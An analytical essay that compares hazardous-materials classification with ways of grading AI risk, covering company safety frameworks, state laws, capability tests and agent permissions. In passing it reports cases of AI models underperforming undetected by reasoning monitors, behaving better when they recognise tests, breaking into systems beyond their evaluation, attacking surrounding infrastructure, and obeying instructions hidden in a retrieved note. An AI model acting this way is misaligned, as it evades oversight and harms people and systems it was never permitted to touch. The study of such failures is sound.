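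OpenAI grades its models under its *Preparedness Framework*, which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention.

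OpenAI does not release a model rated High until it judges that safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. It requires safeguards for a model rated Critical during development as well, even if it plans no release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, explains that a High rating in self-improvement leads only to security controls, while a High rating in biology also leads to measures against misuse if the model is released to the public. The commentary adds that the framework did not specify the response to a Critical rating. OpenAI therefore had to work out many of the details when a model approached that level in August 2026.

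OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Senior management makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed these dangers, but OpenAI said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The next day, Constantin (2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework itself.

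Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets four thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version). A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic's safeguards for such a model include classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests), rewards for people who report ways around the classifiers, and security against theft of the model.

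A model reaches the second threshold if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those for the first threshold and says it will apply them to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry go further and secure such models even against well-funded attackers.

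The third threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic calls this a "capability or usage threshold", and it concerns how the system might act as much as how dangerous its capabilities are. The company promises to report on these systems' abilities and tendencies and on how it monitors them.

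The fourth concerns automated research. Anthropic will treat a model as having reached it if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI-driven research doubles the pace of AI progress. Its planned safeguards include logging and analyzing all critical development work and investing in security against the best-resourced attackers.

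Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They must inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, of their decision. If they justify going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models already pose similar dangers, the board and the trust must approve. Anthropic guarantees a full outside review only if the trust requests one, or if Anthropic has removed important information from a report on a model past the automated-research threshold.

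Anthropic's policy was once closer to hazmat law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version matched capability levels with required safeguards and committed the company to pausing if it could not put them in place. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It also says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has reached a threshold. Hazmat law avoids both problems because it binds every shipper and specifies the tests for classifying materials.

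The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses Critical Capability Levels, which cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. The framework also addresses models that might undermine human control. DeepMind runs tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a level. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the danger is acceptably low, and its own governance bodies review the case before release.

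All three companies decide how dangerous their own models are. Shippers also classify their own goods, but they apply criteria that somebody else wrote.

### Deaths and damage in state law

Two US states have legal definitions of an AI catastrophe. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with very large amounts of computing power. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

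The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

California's figures already appear in company policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company plans to comply with SB 53 and European rules, and Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes the framework's threshold as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage from one incident. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The 47 deaths at Lac-Mégantic would not have met this one on their own, although serious injuries or property damage could have brought the incident above it.

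SB 53 defines how severe a catastrophe must be but doesn't specify how to determine whether a model could cause one. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess the danger, but they choose the thresholds and tests themselves. A similar hazmat law would require shippers to take care with any liquid that might kill 50 people but let each shipper devise its own flash point test.

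### What a capability test can measure

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such tests in unusual detail. It covers a model released in September 2026 and reports four tests for the High threshold in biology. For three of them, the cutoff is roughly the score an expert would need to beat 80 percent of other experts. For the fourth, which tests practical know-how, the cutoff is the score from giving the experts' most common answer to each question.

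| Test | Cutoff | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Practical know-how for biological threats | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passed two of the cutoffs on its unadjusted scores and three when refusals were counted as correct. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, so a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the answer. OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat Astra as High. Astra didn't reach the cutoff on any of OpenAI's four current tests for the Critical threshold.

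Even the adjusted scores may understate what the model can do. OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound, since better instructions, more training, different tools or more time might bring out further abilities. Time mattered in a cyberattack test in which OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and break into it without expert guidance. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, so a one-day test would have recorded a failure. That attack worked on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release.

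A test can also overstate a model's capabilities. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of the flaws during training. In one task, it failed to use the flaw it was given and broke in using a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test with flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

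Evaluators can disagree about a grade even when they have good evidence. OpenAI rates a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. OpenAI decided that Astra met this definition. Irregular, an outside testing company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two results came from different tests, so both may be right. Still, evaluators have to agree on what counts as "hardened", while laboratories measuring an oil's flash point usually don't have to settle that kind of question.

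A harder problem is that a model might do worse on a test than it could. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that when OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform deliberately, the model could do so without being detected by the systems that monitor its written reasoning. Monitoring a model's reasoning therefore cannot guarantee that a low score reflects the model's full ability. Counting refusals as correct would not help either, because a deliberately wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake. Since Astra was following instructions, the result doesn't show that it hid any abilities in its biology tests.

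Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an earlier cyber evaluation, OpenAI built simulations that tempted models to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing their assigned task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable, and that readers should consider the results together with evidence that models notice when they are being evaluated. The simulations measured models' choices rather than their abilities, but a grade based on ability also depends on the model's cooperation.

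A model's abilities can also change after testing if an operator retrains it or connects it to specialized software. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, asked a version of Astra without its biological refusals to reproduce biological AI models from published papers. This version reached 83 percent of the published performance, compared with 69 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A question-and-answer test would miss this ability to build new tools. However, OpenAI found that a version of Astra trained to be helpful without refusing did no better than the ordinary version at predicting how mutations change a protein, and only slightly better at predicting how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve. Removing refusals can expose abilities that a model already has, but it doesn't necessarily add new ones.

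Hazmat law has a sensible rule that a mixture must be tested in the form in which it will travel. Under an equivalent rule for AI, if an operator added a protein-design program to a general model, the two would have to be tested together. This rule would be hard to apply because there are far more combinations of models and tools than evaluators could test, and an operator can change the combination in an afternoon.

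The same ability can be both useful and dangerous. A model that can explain why a virus culture failed can help a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. Chlorine likewise disinfects water but can poison a town, and hazmat law grades it by its toxicity, whatever the buyer intends. But a steel tank keeps chlorine away from people until it reaches the treatment plant without making it a worse disinfectant, while a filter that keeps dangerous knowledge from users often withholds useful knowledge too. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems, and initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to selected testers.

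### Setting the threshold early

The usual reply to these problems is that a cautious threshold doesn't have to be exact. A developer can set the threshold well below the level of ability that would be dangerous, and apply the stronger safeguards whenever it can't show that a model is below it. A model that performs somewhat below its true ability in tests would then still get the right grade.

OpenAI's handling of Astra supports this reply. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On September 1, it said that Astra had met the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, Astra would have spent more than three weeks under the weaker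 rules.

Constantin reported that the new monitoring increased computing needs by about 20 percent, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release as a precaution. Overhead and delays like these give a company a reason to choose a narrower margin next time, particularly if its competitors have not reached the same threshold or do not recognize it.

A margin also works only if the evaluators know roughly how large the error might be. They can allow for a model that needs clearer instructions or another day of work, but they can't easily allow for one that deliberately fails, because the gap between its score and its ability could be any size. OpenAI's cutoffs for the Critical threshold in biology are also provisional. It set three of the four partly through a survey of 14 outside experts, and said it expects to change the methods and thresholds as it learns more.

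Cautious thresholds also become less useful as models improve. If every new model passes a cutoff, the grade no longer separates them. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four High tests in biology because models may have reached the top of the range in which the scores are informative. Regulators can leave a flash point boundary unchanged for years, and when they last changed the criteria for flammable liquids, they let shippers use the old ones for another five years. Anthropic, by contrast, issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

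OpenAI has started to look for an approach that depends less on individual cutoffs. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and error). OpenAI describes full safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration. A safety case can take account of doubts about a test, which a single score would hide, but checking a safety case requires expert judgment, whereas a roadside inspector can check a packing group against a table.

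### Grading the laboratory's agent

Suppose the university's biology agent runs on Astra. The first step is to grade the model without counting its refusals or filters, just as chlorine stays in zone B no matter how strong its tank is. Based on OpenAI's evidence, the model is High in biology but not Critical. Anthropic's first threshold, which also concerns help for people without advanced expertise, would probably apply too.

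The filters could be weaker than usual for this laboratory. Legitimate virology involves many questions that a filter would block, so the researchers may ask the developer for an exemption, which Anthropic's policy allows for trusted users. The agent also has an account with a DNA supplier. Suppliers commonly screen orders for dangerous sequences, and SecureBio tested whether Astra could design orders that evade this screening. The version without biological refusals averaged 0.728, barely above its predecessor's 0.726, but one of its answers was the first SecureBio had seen receive full marks. SecureBio's experts had doubts about whether that answer would work reliably in practice.

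High is therefore a reasonable grade for the agent's biological knowledge, provided that someone tests the model and the laboratory's tools together again whenever the laboratory retrains the model or adds specialized biology software. A cautious regulator might treat the agent as Critical until it has tested the model with those tools, which OpenAI's tests did not include. Keeping that grade permanently would be hard to justify, because none of the four Critical test results exceeded its cutoff.

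Under the hazmat rule for substances with several dangers, the strictest grade takes precedence. Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, so applying this rule would make every agent that ran on it Critical, including the accounting firm's office assistant. Keeping a separate grade for each kind of danger, as OpenAI does, would be more useful because a DNA-screening check does nothing to stop a cyberattack.

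Even with separate grades, the water utility's agent would rank lowest of the three because its model has no special scientific knowledge, although the agent controls the chemicals in a city's drinking water.

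## Sorting by what an AI agent can damage

A regulator who graded each agent by what it controls, rather than by the knowledge in its model, might well rank the water utility's agent first of the three. This kind of grading starts with the asset and considers what the agent can reach, what it is permitted to do there, and how much harm a mistake could cause before someone corrected it.

An experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine shows how much the asset matters. Claude chose the stock and set the prices. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave employees steep discounts when they asked, and once proposed to deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer. An improved version at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The agent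 was unreliable and easy to manipulate, but it could lose only the stock and money that Anthropic had put under its control.

### What determines the damage

An agent's access is the systems and data it can reach, and its permissions are the actions its operator allows it to take there. An agent can have access without permission. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation that *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes as having insufficient safeguards. A regulator should therefore base the worst case on access, and count a permission as a limit only if something outside the model enforces it.

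Autonomy is how much an agent does before a person has to approve or redirect it. Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?* that autonomy depends on how the operator configures the agent, not on its tools. The same coding agent can ask before each command or run a long series of commands from one instruction. Stein cites a survey in which 68 percent of organizations using agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

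Whether an action is reversible depends on its effects, not on whether the command can be undone. An engineer can return a chlorine pump to its old setting in seconds but can't recall water that people have already drunk. Stein mentions agents that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. A company with a recent backup can restore a deleted database, but it can't make exposed records private again once strangers have read them.

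The reach of a failure is the number of people or systems it affects before someone stops it. For the water utility, that is at most everyone who drinks the plant's water. The reach could be much wider if hundreds of utilities used the same model, since one faulty update might cause the same mistake at all of them.

### One model with three permissions

Suppose the utility can give its agent one of three permissions. The model is the same in each case.

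| Permission | What the agent does | Worst case to analyze |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Summarizes sensor readings for staff | It reports normal treatment when treatment has failed, and staff don't check their own gauges |
| Recommend | Proposes a dose, which an engineer enters | It proposes a harmful dose, and the engineer enters it |
| Write | Sets the dose itself | It sets the most harmful dose the pumps allow |

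Even an agent with read-only access can contribute to a worst case if staff act on its error, although staff who still have gauges and alarms can discover the error without the agent. An agent that also has write access can cause the same harm without any human mistake.

Permission to recommend is harder to grade. If the engineer enters whatever the agent proposes, the effect on the city's water is the same as if the agent had permission to write. The worst case is equally bad under both permissions and only its likelihood differs, so a grade based strictly on severity would put them in the same tier. To separate them, a regulator has to give some credit to the engineer's judgment, though the evidence on whether human approval works is a separate matter.

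The worst case also depends on how soon staff detect a mistake. Suppose treated water takes four hours to reach the first homes, and staff test it at the plant every two hours. They would detect a bad dose with at least two hours left to close the outlet. If the utility cut testing to once every six hours because the agent seemed reliable, people could be drinking the water for two hours before anyone knew. A mistake that staff could have contained would then be irreversible, even though the agent's permission hadn't changed.

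Physical limits have to cover failures in both directions. A pump with a low maximum flow doesn't help if the agent turns off the disinfectant and lets germs through, so the plant would also need a minimum flow that the agent can't override.

### The European high-risk category

The European Union's AI Act grades AI systems mainly by their intended use. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU safety laws. It can also be high-risk because its provider, the company that puts it on the market, intends it for one of eight listed areas. One area is critical infrastructure, which includes safety components used in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity.

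The act's definition of a safety component includes a part whose failure endangers people or property, so an agent that sets chlorine doses would seem to qualify. But the act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect people or equipment but that the infrastructure can function without. It gives water pressure monitoring as an example. A provider could try to argue that an agent that handles routine dosing is part of the plant's normal operation and therefore not a safety component. That would be strange, because an agent that only monitored the pressure would get a stricter grade than one that controlled the chemicals.

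The act also exempts systems in the listed areas that do only narrow or preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk. A read-only agent that summarizes sensor data might qualify. The provider makes this assessment itself and must document it.

High-risk systems must meet requirements for risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. These requirements do not yet bind a water utility's supplier, because the EU has delayed them, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. They are now due to apply on December 2, 2027, for the listed areas, including critical infrastructure, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

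The act does not define "agent". In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's legal duties depend on the field it works in, the external actions it takes, and whose rights those actions affect. They advise providers to start by listing all of the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A regulator grading agents by potential damage would need almost the same list.

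The high-risk category is less useful for finding the most severe worst cases. It includes an agent that screens job applications, because the act protects fundamental rights as well as safety, and it does not grade that agent differently from one that runs a power grid. The office assistant would normally fall outside the category. So would the laboratory's agent, even though it can order DNA, because biology is not one of the eight areas and the act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. The act has separate rules for developers of the most powerful models, but those rules cover the model, not the laboratory's purchasing account.

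In a broader criticism, Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the act assumes a system has clear limits when it enters use, its risks stay fairly stable, and each company has a distinct role. Agents fit all three assumptions poorly. For example, the utility would take on the legal duties of a provider if it bought a general office agent and connected it to the dosing pumps. That resembles the hazmat principle of assigning duties by task, but the utility might lack information that only the model's developer has.

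### Nuclear plants, state laws and utilities

A 2024 joint paper by nuclear regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada bases the amount of oversight an AI system needs on the consequences of its failure and its degree of autonomy. On this approach, a program that helps engineers search maintenance records would need little oversight, while one that adjusted a reactor's controls by itself would need a great deal. The paper's principles are not binding.

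For the water utility, this approach distinguishes an agent that recommends changes from one that writes them itself, which severity alone cannot do. A person who must approve an action has a chance to stop it, so autonomy is a rough proxy for how likely an error is to become an accident. However, an operator could get a lower grade by adding an approval step that nobody takes seriously.

Montana regulates the asset more directly. Its Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, applies when a critical AI system controls critical infrastructure in whole or in part. The organization deploying the system must write a risk management policy that considers recognized standards, such as those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. An agent that sets doses clearly has control, and one that reads sensors does not. Lawyers could argue about one that makes recommendations. But under this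 law, as with the packing group at Lac-Mégantic, a correct classification would change few of the precautions.

New York's RAISE Act covers the developers of frontier models, which it defines by the computing power and money needed to train them. Matias and Zhang argue that computing thresholds cannot account for agents, and that autonomy, deployment context and tool use would be better criteria. A small model that was cheap to train could run a pumping station and still fall below New York's threshold, regardless of how many people the station supplied.

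In *Load-Bearing*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in December 2026, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky explain why utilities need particular attention. If an AI model fails at a bank, they write, a customer might get an unnecessary fraud alert, but a failure at an electric or water utility could cut off supplies. The comparison is a little unfair to utilities, because permissions matter in both industries, and a bank's agent with permission to move money could do much more than send false alerts.

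Pendleton and colleagues' point about timing is more useful for grading. They expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer opportunities for people to intervene or reverse course. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. A utility that has dismissed its night staff can't return to manual dosing by switching off the agent. AI also depends on electricity, water and telecommunications, so an agent might stop working in the very emergency when it is most needed. A regulator should therefore analyze what happens if the agent stops, as well as what happens if it does something harmful.

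### How R-BED sets a tier

In November 2026, an independent researcher published *R-BED* (Risk-Based Evaluability Design; Srivastava, 2026), a procedure that combines many of these criteria. It grades each way a system could cause harm and evaluates the whole deployment, including its data and safeguards, not just the model.

The evaluator first gives each possible harm a consequence class from 1 (low) to 4 (severe), and rates how widely it could spread from 1 (narrow) to 4 (broad). Safeguards don't lower the consequence class. If the water utility's agent can set doses, a mass poisoning would be class 4 even with a good alarm.

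The evaluator then lists the agent's permitted actions and gives each a reversibility class. R0 actions have no effect outside the system, R1 actions are automatically reversible, R2 actions take effort or compensation to reverse, and R3 actions are irreversible. The operator decides which classes require human approval. Reading a sensor is R0. Changing the dose might be R1 if equipment corrects it before the water leaves the plant, but R3 if people drink the water first.

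Safeguards are graded on a separate scale from L0 to L3. At L0 a safeguard exists, and at L1 someone has reviewed its design. L2 requires test results that meet a limit fixed in advance, and L3 requires an independent party to verify those results. The evaluator also judges whether the evidence is current, stale or unresolved, and whether staff would detect a problem before it caused harm. The evaluator then applies six rules in order, and the first one that fits sets the tier. The table combines the rules that lead to the same tier and adds Srivastava's suggested schedule of checks.

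| Situation | Tier | Human review | Safeguard retest | Longest authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 3 or 4, with safeguards below L2, stale or unresolved evidence, or detection that may be too slow | T1 | Weekly | Monthly | 90 days |
| Class 3, class 4 or irreversible harm, with verified safeguards and current evidence; also class 2 with broad reach and weak safeguards or evidence | T2 | Monthly | Quarterly | 180 days |
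| Other class 2 harm; also class 1 with broad reach and weak safeguards | T3 | Quarterly | Twice a year | 365 days |
| Everything else | T4 | Yearly | Yearly | 365 days |

For class 4 or irreversible harm, T2 also requires fast detection. If the utility installs a separate controller that rejects dangerous doses but hasn't tested it, the agent belongs in T1. If independent engineers show that the controller works and that staff would notice a failure in time, the agent moves to T2 and can go no lower. Unlike chlorine's hazard zone, the grade depends partly on how recent the evidence is, so the agent returns to T1 if the evidence becomes stale.

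Srivastava illustrates the testing with an invented refund agent. In 3 of 20 tests, instructions hidden in a retrieved note cause the agent to attempt a refund above its limit. The operator adds a check outside the model, and none of 60 forced attempts then completes a refund. This result shows only that the true failure rate is probably below about 6 percent. A failure rate that high may be tolerable for a small trial of refunds but far too high for a city's water supply.

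The tier mainly determines how often people check the system, while other R-BED rules determine whether it can operate. For example, if a possible harm is severe or irreversible, the person who authorizes the system must be independent of both its evaluators and its business owner.

R-BED's treatment of irreversible harm is questionable. Srivastava classes the disclosure of one customer's data as moderate in severity but irreversible, and therefore high-consequence. By the same reasoning, the office assistant would be in T2 because it could send a confidential file to a stranger, and so would the water utility's agent once its safeguards were verified. Read literally, the rules can also place a system with weak safeguards in a less demanding tier, since an irreversible class 2 harm with narrow reach belongs in T2 if the safeguards are verified but in T3 if they are not. Srivastava presumably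 intended T2 as a minimum in both cases, but an operator who wants the less demanding tier might choose the literal reading.

Nobody has tested whether the procedure reduces harm. Srivastava says so, describes the schedules as illustrative, and lists seven hypotheses for others to test. One is that trained reviewers would agree more often than chance on which cases are high-consequence, which is a low standard compared with a flash point test.

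### How many agents would be in a high tier

Frequent checks on the top tier are practical only if it contains a manageable number of deployments. Nobody has counted the deployments that would qualify, but Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, studied 177,436 tools that developers published for AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026.

The tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. Developers publish them in packages called MCP servers. Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery, then used a Claude model to remove invalid entries and classify the tools. This reduced 73,338 possible servers to 19,388. Human checkers agreed with 81 percent of the model's decisions about whether a tool reads information, analyzes it or acts on another system.

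About 51 percent of the published tools read information, 13 percent analyze it, and 36 percent take action. But action tools' share of downloads rose from 27 to 65 percent over the 16 months. General-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer, rose from 41 to 50 percent of downloads.

Software and other information technology accounted for 67 percent of the tools. Business management, finance and customer service accounted for another 18 percent. Only 199 tools, about 0.1 percent, were mainly for managing energy and power systems. Another 664 were for industry and agriculture, and 1,358 were for transport and logistics.

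To estimate the stakes, Stein used a US survey in which workers report how their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances. Most action tools support occupations in the middle of that scale, such as administering computer systems. Finance is the main exception, with more tools for high-stakes occupations than expected from the overall pattern. The number of servers that can execute payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the study, notes a concentration of cryptocurrency tools that allow direct and potentially irreversible transactions.

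Stein graded payment tools on a scale like the water utility's three permissions. At the lowest level, an agent can only view payments. At each higher level in turn, it can create a payment request, pay through a company such as PayPal, or pay directly, for example in cryptocurrency. Direct payment is the hardest to reverse, but the account balance limits the loss.

We cannot tell from these figures what share of agents belongs in a high tier. They cover only public tools, and a utility might well keep its control software private, so Stein describes them as a lower bound on what agents can do. Download data were available for only 3,854 of the servers, and a download shows that someone installed a tool, not that an agent used it. The survey also rates occupations rather than tools. Doctors make high-stakes decisions, but the medical tools Stein found performed tasks such as processing images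 and could not authorize prescriptions.

General-purpose tools are the hardest to sort. A browser tool counts as ordinary software unless someone uses it to log an agent in to something like a water plant's control page. The worst damage an agent could do with the tool therefore depends on the account it is logged in to, which the study could not observe. Stein suggests that future studies could record how reversible and consequential agents' actions are.

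The results still help in choosing criteria. A tier limited to agents that control physical infrastructure would probably be small, because most published tools are for other work. A tier for every agent that can operate a browser or a computer could include a large share of all agents, which would leave inspectors little time for the ones that control infrastructure such as water plants.

### When permissions and authority change

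Engin and Hand (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Categories*, object that fixed tiers suit agents badly because developers update agents, the agents' data change, and operators find new uses for them. An update can also make an existing permission more dangerous. If the water utility adopted a model as good at cyberattacks as OpenAI's Astra, restricting it to reading sensors would give less protection than before.

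Engin and Hand are especially concerned about authority that shifts without any formal change. They report that human reviewers in credit scoring have increasingly deferred to software meant only to support their decisions. Doctors may likewise come to trust a diagnostic system so much that they rarely overrule it, although it officially gives only advice.

Engin and Hand would continuously measure three things: who makes the decisions, how far the system runs without human intervention, and who is responsible when something goes wrong. Oversight would change when a system crosses a threshold on one of these measures, such as the point at which people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples. They would keep fixed tiers, such as those in the EU's AI Act, as a baseline and adjust oversight within them. They acknowledge that researchers still have to develop reliable measures.

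A defender of fixed tiers can reply that a change in an agent's permissions should trigger a new grade. Srivastava builds this into R-BED. Each piece of evidence comes with a list of the components it depends on, including permissions. When a component changes, the evidence may remain valid, need a review or a new test, or become invalid, depending on the size of the change and the importance of the component. If the utility let its agent set doses instead of recommending them, it could not keep relying on tests in which an engineer entered every dose.

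This works well for deliberate changes to permissions, because software can record who made them and when. Other changes are easier to miss. Small adjustments can add up to a large one, and R-BED leaves each organization to set its own limit on them. The asset can change too. If the city connects a neighboring town to the plant, more people are in danger even though the agent's permissions haven't changed. An agent that can write and run code might also make new tools for itself, so the operator's list of permissions would no longer describe everything it can do.

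An agent's authority can grow without any change to its permissions, so regrading only when permissions change can miss the shift. Suppose an engineer must approve every dose but has accepted all of the agent's recommendations for six months. The agent may in effect be setting the doses, but nothing triggers a new grade because no permission has changed.

A strict worst-case grade avoids this problem by assuming that the engineer will approve anything. The agent would be in the top tier from its first day, so the grade could not become too low as the engineer came to trust the agent more. But the utility would get no credit for keeping the engineer, and might remove the approval step to save money.

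A regulator could instead assign the tier by the worst case and relax some of that tier's requirements if human oversight is good. Srivastava would credit human oversight only if staff catch deliberately planted errors at a realistic workload. The utility could insert harmful recommendations into a simulation of the plant. If its engineers approved them, the regulator could apply the requirements for an agent that sets doses itself. The rate at which engineers reject recommendations would be a poor measure of oversight, because it could fall either when the agent improves or when people stop checking.

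## Quantity thresholds and harm that adds up

Grading each agent separately doesn't account for how many there are. If the accounting firm's assistant sends a confidential file to a stranger, one client suffers. If a faulty update makes 80,000 such assistants do the same thing in one afternoon, the harm could be severe, yet every assistant would still be in a low tier. Hazmat regulators face a similar problem, since a truckload of a substance may cause a disaster even if a can of it is only a nuisance. They set thresholds for weight, points and radioactivity.

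### Kind and amount

What a substance does to people depends on the kind of substance, and how many people it reaches depends largely on the amount. Thresholds also keep small jobs affordable. Without them, a decorator with ten cans of paint in a van would need the same training and paperwork as a paint distributor.

US rules on warning signs for vehicles consider both the type and the quantity of hazardous material. Under eCFR's *General placarding requirements*, a vehicle needs placards for any quantity of poison gas, the more dangerous explosives, materials that are dangerous when wet, and a few other cargoes. Most other hazardous materials, including flammable liquids and corrosives, need placards in non-bulk packages such as cans and drums only if the vehicle carries at least 454 kilograms (1,001 pounds) of them, including packaging. A truck can therefore carry 1,000 pounds of canned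 solvent without placards, but it needs them for one small cylinder of chlorine.

### The European points system

Under the US threshold, a pound of strong solvent counts the same as a pound of weak acid. ADR, the European road treaty, weights substances by danger, giving each a transport category from 0 to 4 that usually follows its packing group. The figures below come from the Irish Health and Safety Authority's *New ADR Guide for Business*. They match those in the July 2026 version of the British Health and Safety Executive's *Main exemptions*, which has extra categories for explosives.

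| Transport category | Typical goods | Limit if carried alone (kg or liters) | Factor for mixed loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Specified goods of extreme danger | 0 | No exemption |
| 1 | Most of packing group I | 20 | 50 |
| 2 | Most of packing group II | 333 | 3 |
| 3 | Most of packing group III | 1,000 | 1 |
| 4 | Specified goods of low danger | Unlimited | Not counted |

For a mixed load, the company multiplies each quantity by its factor and adds the results. If the total is 1,000 points or less, the load is exempt from most of the treaty.

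Suppose a van carries 100 liters of lacquer in group II and 600 liters of paint in group III. The lacquer counts for 300 points and the paint for 600, so the total is 900 and the load is exempt. Another 50 liters of lacquer would add 150 points and bring the total to 1,050. The full rules would then apply to everything in the van, including the paint.

Below the limit, the van needs no orange warning plates and the driver needs no special certificate. The driver must still have general training and carry a fire extinguisher.

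Each factor is roughly 1,000 divided by the category's limit, so the points measure how much of a shared allowance the load uses. The original lacquer uses 30 percent of the allowance and the paint 60 percent.

The system is convenient but crude. It adds kilograms of gas to liters of paint, and it ranks thousands of substances with a handful of factors. Chlorine has a special factor of 20, so a van can carry 50 kilograms of it in cylinders under the exemption, while US law requires placards for any amount. Both sets of regulators know how toxic chlorine is, but they disagree about how much of it justifies the extra requirements. They do agree about tanks, which never qualify for the European exemption.

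### Radioactive limits and the dose behind them

Limits for radioactive cargo have a more explicit basis. Regulators measure the cargo by its activity, the number of atoms that decay each second. One terabecquerel (TBq) is a trillion decays per second. The same activity can be far more harmful in one substance than in another, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets two values for each radioactive isotope. A1 applies to solid or sealed material that cannot disperse, and A2 applies to everything else.

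*Update of the Q system to derive the A1/A2 basic values* (Louis, 2024) explains how experts calculate these values. They assume that a severe accident has wrecked a package and that someone stands one meter away for 30 minutes. They then work out how much radioactivity would give that person a dose of 50 millisieverts, which was the annual limit for radiation workers when the IAEA adopted the model.

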